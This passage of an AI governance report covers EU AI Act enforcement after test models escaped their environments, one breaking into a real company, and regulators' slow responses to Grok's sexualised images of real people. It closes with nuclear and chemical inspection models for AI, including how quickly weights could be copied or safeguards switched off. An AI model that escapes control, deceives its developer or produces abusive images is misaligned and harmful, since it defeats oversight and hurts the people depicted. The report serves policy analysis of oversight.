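The laws also differ in what counts as an incident, which may matter more than their deadlines. In California, a model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Larkmoor might therefore never have to report Wren's break-in to California. New York's law, as amended in 2026, borrows much of California's wording, so its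 shorter deadline may not help either. The EU code expressly covers cyberattacks, so it is the most likely of the three to apply to a breach that hurt nobody. None of the three requires the authority that receives a report to warn other governments.

### From a question to a fine

Formal enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must include a reason, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company then risks a fine for failing to answer.

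The next step is to test the model, which Article 92 allows when the information from a request is not enough to assess compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In the second case, the text does not require the Office to request information first. In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

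Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the procedural rules of July 2026, the testers' access can include the model's trained parameters, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, a protection that a hired auditor would have to negotiate.

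The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the experts chosen. These checks are reasonable, but many of the people who know frontier models best work for organisations that test them under agreements with developers. The Commission can also directly appoint members of its 60-strong panel, which includes Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

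An evaluation under Article 92 would help the Office judge whether a model is likely to break out again. It would be less useful for establishing what happened in July, because that requires old logs and information about how the test environment was designed and what the staff who ran it decided. The Office can request the documents under Article 91, but neither article mentions entering a company's offices or interviewing its engineers.

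Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are called requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. It can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model does not require such a concern, but any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

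The last step is a fine. Article 101 caps it at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkmoor had a turnover of €10 billion, the most it could pay would be €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million.

To fine the company, the Commission must show that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must reflect how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. By contrast, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

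Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can ask for more time, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission's only deadline is a five-year limitation period. Each request or other formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

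If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. But it must still show that the Act probably applied to the conduct, and whether the Act applied to the summer breaches is disputed.

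### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. The first covers models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* stresses that the "sole purpose" condition is strict, and OpenAI and Anthropic build their models to sell. The second, in Article 2(8), is more useful to them. It covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

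The lawyers Constantin cites read the second exemption as putting both incidents outside the Office's authority, because they happened during testing. This reading fits the plain wording. It also serves a good purpose, since developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and some of the most useful tests are dangerous. If every failed test exposed a company to a fine, some might test less.

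The opposite reading, which Stanciuc attributes to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then be the company's failure to foresee and limit the danger of its tests, and the break-in would be evidence of that failure. The Act gives this reading some support. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would seem to have no purpose there if all development before release were exempt. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists both loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that these developers must address.

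A defender of the first reading could reply that a duty to assess development risks arises only once the model is on the market. The developer would then have to review how it built the model, but would have no obligations to the EU for a model it never released. This would matter most for OpenAI's unreleased model. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market during the test.

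The EU AI Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering data on how a system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that reaches a real company by leaving its test environment against its developer's wishes doesn't fit that definition well. The case for calling the test "real-world" would be stronger if the developer had knowingly connected it to outside systems. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses health care, warns that the boundary between laboratory research and real-world deployment is blurred and that developers might exploit this, for example by supplementing simulated environments with live data.

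The dispute also affects reporting. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a pre-release test, it may also remove the duty to report a break-in, and the Commission would then learn of such incidents only when companies chose to tell it. Both companies did so in July, and Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the Commission under the AI Act. This does not prove that the Act applied, since a cautious company might report an incident while doubting that it had to.

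Timing is also a difficulty. The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and the breaches came just before that date. A company could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could answer that the duty already existed, or focus on any weakness in the company's precautions that continued after 2 August 2026. The answers to its question about what each company has changed since the incidents would help with the second approach.

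The Commission's reading of the risk-assessment duty seems the better one, at least for a company that already sells frontier models in the EU. Treating the break-ins themselves as violations would be much harder. The Court of Justice would have the final say if a company challenged a fine.

### Why the inquiry was slow

By 4 December, 126 days had passed since the official confirmed that the Commission knew of both incidents. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 3.6 months, it grew about 2.2-fold in that time. The exact date of the October requests is not public, so the table gives a range for the two longer stages.

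| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the official's statement on 31 July to the start of the powers | 2 days |
| From the start of the powers to the questions about the breaches | 68–90 days |
| From those questions to 4 December, with the replies still under assessment | 34–56 days |

The longest delay therefore came before the Office formally asked about the breaches. The Office could have sent a request on its first working day with the new powers, so the law did not directly cause this delay. The procedural rules did not take effect until 10 August, but they concern evaluations and fines, and the Office did not need them to request information.

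The main cause seems to have been the Office's preference for informal talks. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough. Mätzler, who saw the earlier supervision from the providers' side, describes it as "very cooperative". According to the Euronews report that Constantin relays, OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily in this case, and the Office sent formal requests only after judging those documents insufficient.

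Engineers may explain a failure more frankly in a meeting than lawyers will in a formal reply, and companies that expect a fair hearing have less reason to delay reporting bad news. But the Office could have continued the talks while a formal deadline was running. If it had included its questions about the breaches in the letters of 24 August, it would have asked them 46 to 68 days sooner.

The companies share some of the responsibility if their first documents were inadequate. It is hard to judge how much, because neither those documents nor the later replies are public. A company may have withheld something important, or the Office may not have known what to ask until October. The panel's contribution after its 9 October meeting makes the second explanation plausible, but a company that left out obvious facts would still be at fault.

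Staffing probably mattered more after the replies arrived. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counted 40 people working on AI safety, and The Next Web put the unit with the new powers at 36 in late July. A team of that size can write to two companies quickly, but reading technical logs from both while handling the August replies from other developers is much more work. The Office has a lead scientific adviser and can draw on the panel, but panel members have other jobs and first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, so the Office was still working out part of its testing method.

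The Office had not yet reached the stage of seeking access to the models, so access does not appear to have slowed the inquiry. In the statement Stanciuc quotes, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". If it later evaluates a model, access could cause the next delay, because the developer would have to prepare a secure environment and could ask for more time or object to the chosen experts.

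Legal doubt may also have made the Office careful. Losing a first case over the research exemption would weaken later ones, so the Office had reason to collect good evidence before opening proceedings. That would better justify taking time over the replies than waiting until October to ask the questions.

Opening proceedings would not be quick either. If the Commission opened a case on 15 December and sent its preliminary findings the same day, the developer would have until at least 5 January to reply, and a real case would take much longer. (The Commission's action over Grok's image tool is separate and falls under a different EU law.) A settlement might be faster. Under Article 93, a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, for example by isolating its tests better, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This could make the next test safer within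 weeks, but the courts would have no occasion to decide whether the Act covers such tests.

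## How national regulators responded to Grok's image tool

Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real people on request and posted them publicly on the social network X. Anyone with an X account could see the problem, whereas the AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic what had gone wrong in their tests. Some governments blocked Grok within two weeks, but the main British and EU investigations were still open eleven months later.

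### The first five weeks

Users of X can tag Grok's account under a photo and ask for a change, and Grok posts the edited picture as a reply. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the feature's launch to 29 December 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

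*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making and posting such an image used to take four steps. An abuser had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. Grok combined these steps in one public reply, which made the abuse easier to commit but also easier to measure.

Press reports supply the dates for India, Indonesia and Malaysia in this table.

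| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to report what it is doing about the images |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 8–9 January | X limits image-making through Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
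| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users |
| 16 January | California demands that xAI stop |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opens its own |

The authorities used different legal powers. India warned X that it could lose its protection from liability for its users' posts. Ofcom (2026) gave X what Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, calls a "firm deadline", then investigated it under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited state criminal and civil law in a cease and desist letter to xAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). xAI had five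 days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The European Commission announced a case under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

X's first public reply held users responsible. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like people who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's own account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". But a chatbot can write such an admission without anyone at xAI checking it, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew.

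### Blocking first, investigating later

A government can block a service as soon as officials have seen the images, without knowing how the system works or whether the company was careless. Indonesia did so 12 days after the feature launched. Indonesia and Malaysia both restored access within about three weeks, after X added safeguards.

X also acted quickly, introducing its first restriction within four days of Ofcom's contact and announcing a second five or six days later, long before any regulator had reached a finding. Several governments were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to say which one prompted the restrictions.

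A national block also restricts only users in that country. When Malaysia blocks Grok, someone elsewhere can still use it to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo. X's change to Grok's account, by contrast, applied to users everywhere.

Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). His objection is weak when applied to the images themselves, because British law already prohibited sharing intimate images of people without their consent, but stronger when applied to everything else a block would remove. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations in February and March and confirmed 1,526 in which Grok made an intimate image on request, or about one in 1,300. Blocking Grok would have stopped the other conversations too,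 and blocking X would have stopped far more.

That ratio comes from the period after X's restrictions, though, and it was much worse in early January. One such image can also do more harm than the loss of many chatbot answers. Switching off image editing and leaving the rest of the service running would be more proportionate, and is close to what X eventually did.

Ofcom needs a court order to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from it. The court can issue an interim order before Ofcom's final decision, but only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm in Britain. Ofcom (2026) answered the free-expression objection by saying that the law sets a high bar for such orders and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely. *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026)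 reported that Ofcom officials were still keeping the option open in late January. X's restrictions probably made an order harder to justify, because the power is meant for serious and continuing violations.

### Counting the images from outside

Researchers could sample Grok's posts without X's consent, and the first results appeared within days.

| Who counted | Period | Sample | What they counted | Share |
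|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | 25 December–1 January | About 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, the day Ofcom first contacted X. Bouchaud had finished collecting the images for *Grok Unleashed* (2026) only four days earlier.

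CCDH, a nonprofit that studies online hate, produced the most widely quoted estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and used AI to help classify them. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 met this definition. CCDH applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in the 11 days and estimated that about three million were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

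If the sample was random, chance adds little error to the larger estimate. With a share *p* of 0.65 and a sample *n* of 20,000, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so its range is much wider in proportion, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors in classification could matter much more. If 5% of the images that CCDH counted as sexualised were not, the total would fall by 150,000, five times the margin from chance. The definition matters even more. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women, covered nine days instead of 11 and aimed to be conservative. Its journalists used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

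Neither total shows how many images were illegal. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the people pictured had consented, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users were probably editing pictures of themselves, and a picture of an adult in swimwear may be legal even when it is abusive. But regulators did not need an exact number to decide whether to act urgently, because even a small fraction of either estimate would have been a serious problem.

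Outside checks also found that 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH had identified were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that others remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

### Did X's changes work?

AI Forensics repeated its test on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is good evidence of improvement, but X announced its second restriction on 14 January, so the retest can't show how much that restriction added to the first. The first restriction may also have lowered the share partly by changing who could make requests.

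The changes left gaps. A week after the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics could make images far more explicit than it could on X, including full nudity. Outsiders can test the app this way, but they can't sample what other people make there in private, so the total number of such images is unknown.

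Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, made the most careful later check. From 19 February to 27 March they repeatedly collected the latest conversations on Grok's public replies page. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 of these could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The model was wrong in 42% of the cases it flagged, so without the human check the study would have considerably overstated the abuse.

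In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these cases lowers the share to 2.94%. X may have removed some of the 1,436 missing images because they were abusive, so the share is somewhat uncertain. Even if all of them were abusive, it would still be only about 5.8%.

This figure cannot be compared with CCDH's 65% to show that abuse fell by 95%, because CCDH counted any image that looked sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request. Their result is more useful for testing X's January promise that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The researchers found cases throughout the five weeks, and about 42% of them involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body.

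Nine of the 839 users responsible for the abuse made a fifth of the confirmed requests, so X could have prevented many cases by suspending those accounts. It would have needed better safeguards to stop the 669 users who made only one confirmed request.

### Why the investigations took longer

A sample shows how often a kind of image appears, but Ofcom has to decide whether X properly assessed the risk beforehand, took proportionate precautions and removed illegal images quickly. Much of the evidence is inside the company, and X has a right to answer before any decision. A mistake in an enforcement decision could be more serious than one in a research paper, because the company could use it to overturn a fine in court.

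Ofcom moved quickly at first, sending binding requests for information to X within a week of opening the case. In February and March, its staff also tested X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). Outside researchers do similar tests, so testing is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

By 14 October, 275 days into the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom announced that day that its investigation would concentrate on illegal content and set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

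The Commission's case depends on a similar question, whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An omission like this is quick to establish, but it is harder to decide whether the law required X to include Grok. Vergnolle argues that it did, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out such services at will.

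Outsiders are fast partly because they leave these questions to others, but they may not always be able to collect the data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. X also sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. A regulator with binding powers can demand the data even if X makes its posts harder to collect.

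### Many cases, little shared evidence

| Authority | What it is examining | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X's duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content | Open, with no finding or fine by its October update |
| ICO | How X and xAI used personal data in developing and running Grok | Opened on 3 February |
| European Commission | X's assessment and reduction of the risks from Grok | Undecided on 3 December |
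| California | xAI's role in making and spreading the images | In February, still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped |
| Virginia and Oregon | Musk's companies, including SpaceX, now xAI's parent | Lawsuits reported on 23 November |

Some of this division follows from the law. Ofcom can investigate X because X's users share images with one another. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes privately for one user. California could pursue xAI directly. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports Bonta's complaint that xAI still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualised content. The lawsuits reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) came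 ten months after the uproar.

Ofcom and the Commission overlap much more, since both are asking whether X assessed the danger of the same feature on its platform. One request for X's internal risk documents could have served both if they had a legal way to share the answer. Ofcom's February update describes close contact with the ICO "and others" and mentions the Commission's case only as another investigation. Within the EU, Ireland's media regulator is supporting the Commission, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. AI Forensics passed suspected images of minors to French regulators. The evidence most clearly available to every government was outside researchers' published work, which could not show what X knew before the launch.

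A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. The ban could still speed up future cases if it lets regulators prove a violation from what a tool produces. Testing a tool takes days, while judging a company's risk assessment has so far taken most of a year.

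## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors as models

The regulators that investigated Grok each worked under their own law and had few ways to share evidence. Nuclear and chemical weapons control each have one international body whose inspections most countries have agreed to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. People who want an international AI inspectorate often take one of these bodies as a model.

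### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA applied its checks, known as safeguards, in 190 countries in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It does this with a small staff. An IAEA publication counts about 275 inspectors who regularly make site visits, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The work has five main parts:

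1. The country declares what nuclear material it has and how its facilities work, and reports any changes.
2. Inspectors check the accounts. They take what a facility had at the start of a period, add what it received, subtract what it shipped out, and compare the answer with what is there now.
3. They put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone has touched the material between visits. In 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals.
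4. They take samples of the material, to confirm that it is what the country says, and of the surroundings, where traces may reveal undeclared work.
5. They can ask to see places that routine inspections do not cover.

Accounting for nuclear material is the most important of these safeguards, but measurement error limits its accuracy. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% is 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help detect removals that accounting could miss.

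Inspectors also can't measure everything. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's bomb threshold for this material is 25 kg, so a thief would have to empty five cans. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the emptied cans, an inspector must check 37 cans at random. For a 20% chance, she needs to check only five. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary lists 90% and 20% as its "high" and "low" detection probabilities.

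Nuclear inspectors give facilities little notice. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, they must announce a routine visit at least 24 hours ahead if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week ahead otherwise. They can make some visits without warning.

Routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared facilities. After undeclared nuclear work was discovered in some countries under inspection, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if the location is on a site they are already visiting. In 2024, 137 countries had both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

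### A deadline based on the weapon

The IAEA bases its deadline for detecting a diversion of nuclear material on how long a country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the country has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished every other component.

| Diverted material | Time to make bomb parts | IAEA goal for noticing |
|---|---|---|
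| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in other unirradiated forms | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals come from the 2001 glossary and can be longer for countries where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. For metal, the goal is at least three times as long as the conversion time, so the IAEA could meet the goal and still detect a diversion too late.

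### What the deadline would be for AI

An AI inspectorate could borrow this method by choosing a forbidden act and working out how fast a well-prepared country could finish it. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the country where the invented company Larkmoor is based decides to cheat. The country already has the chips, the data and working code. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so *N* chips would need 10^26 / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds. The table is also based on Larkmoor's finished model filling one terabyte and a thief copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

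| Forbidden act | Time needed | Checks that could catch it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 10,000 chips | 289 days | Visits every few months |
| Training on 100,000 chips | 29 days | Visits every week or two |
| Copying the finished model | 13 minutes | Continuous monitoring |
| Switching off a safeguard | Seconds | Continuous monitoring |

Even 29 days would be tight if the inspectors also had to test the model, since METR needs one to two weeks for a single evaluation. If someone copied the model, an alarm after 13 minutes would come too late to recover it, so good security beforehand matters more than fast detection.

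In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage compares nuclear weapons and AI in terms of "breakout time", the interval between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. Brundage thinks the equivalent for some important changes in AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities may take months.

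The threshold would also need revision. The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same quantities for a bomb, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In AI, however, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap on operations would permit increasingly capable models.

### Inspection on suspicion

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of violating it can request a challenge inspection, which the suspected country has no right to refuse. The convention and its verification annex, which FAS reproduces, set strict time limits for these inspections.

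| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| The suspected country learns which site the inspectors want | At least 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| The country starts recording the vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| The inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
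| The inspection ends, unless the country agrees to extend it | After 84 hours |

The inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, so a suspected country cannot stop it by prolonging the debate. But if the inspectors arrived 12 hours after naming the site, the country could still keep them out until five days after it learned the location.

Once inside, the inspectors work under *managed access*, which protects secrets unrelated to the inspection. The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also allows managed access, including to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still get credible assurance that the site holds nothing undeclared.

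These rules would need to change for AI. Five days is often too short to remove every trace of a chemical from a building, but Larkmoor could delete a model and its logs in an afternoon. Recording the vehicles that leave the site would not reveal a copy of the model sent over a network. Inspectors can also do their work at a chemical plant with the computers logged off, but at Larkmoor they would need to examine the computers themselves.

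### Why no state has requested one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but did not ask for an inspection. In 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why Washington did not have the sites inspected if it knew enough about them to attack them.

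A country that requests an inspection takes several risks. It must openly accuse another government, which may retaliate. It must also identify the site as exactly as possible, with coordinates to the nearest second if it can, and this may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors then find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not request inspections of a violator backed by a great power.

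Members also have milder options. The UN's disarmament research institute found that the OPCW had successfully handled a range of lapses with measures such as informal clarification and technical help (UNIDIR, 2023). Challenge inspections may also deter some violations by being available, but nobody can measure how many. An AI treaty that relied on governments to accuse each other would probably have the same trouble, especially if the suspect were the United States or China.

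### Iran before and after the bombing

Inspectors can discover a violation without having the power to end it, as the case of Iran shows. In the early 2000s, after Iranian whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, the IAEA inspected it and found Iran in violation, as Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* The IAEA can't punish anyone, so in 2006 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

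| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites; Iran suspends cooperation |
| November 2025 | Inspectors are back at many of the undamaged sites |
| February 2026 | Fighting stops all inspections |
| Early June 2026 | Inspectors return to one site, the Bushehr power plant |
| 10 June 2026 | The board demands access and an account of the uranium |
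| 9 September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 |
| 19 November 2026 | Bushehr is still the only site inspected in the past quarter |

The date of the board's finding comes from The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates a finding of non-compliance to June 2026. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the board stopped short of a referral that month.

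The main worry is 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that inspectors last verified in June 2025, according to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2026). Even at 20% enrichment, the minimum that counts as "highly enriched", it would contain 88 kg of uranium-235, three and a half times the bomb threshold. Murphy (2026) reports that some of it was close to weapons grade (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but it has not seen this uranium for almost 18 months.

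Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks in November and argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Press TV, an Iranian state outlet). He had said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The danger is real, and it is hard to ask a country to reveal where its uranium is while it fears another attack. But the four Western governments pressing Iran reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to access. Iran has also refused to send updated reports on its material, even though these would not require anyone to enter a damaged building.

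The Security Council is unlikely to act as it did in 2006, because China and Russia voted against the September referral and each has a veto. The inspectors' procedure was much the same both times, so the different outcome depends on relations between the great powers.

Before the bombing, inspectors knew a lot about Iran's programme but could not stop it. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but it ended what Grossi calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that accounts, seals and cameras provide. If Iran let inspectors back into the sites, they would have to find the uranium and measure it again.

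### Syria's chemical attacks

The OPCW took much longer to reach a finding on Syria. Its investigators found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for several chemical attacks in late March 2017. The organisation's council took up the finding in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Wasil writes that Russia backed Syria and the Security Council blocked stricter measures.

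Syria has since become more open, at least about nuclear matters. The EU (2026) praised it in September for helping the IAEA carry out checks at several locations. The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 probably contributed more to this change than any inspector's report did.

Even without enforcement, inspectors can establish facts that governments would otherwise dispute or never learn. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it.

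### Twenty-four nuclear tools applied to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the IAEA's tools could work for AI, leaving aside whether AI should have its own IAEA. Krawec lists 24 tools from three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news and tips from other states. The IAEA compares these streams, so a false declaration would go undetected only if it agreed with the inspectors' samples and public evidence.

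For each tool, Krawec looks for a counterpart in model development and in computing hardware. Krawec then assesses how feasible each counterpart is by asking how hard the technology is, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to do it, and whether it could start within a year.

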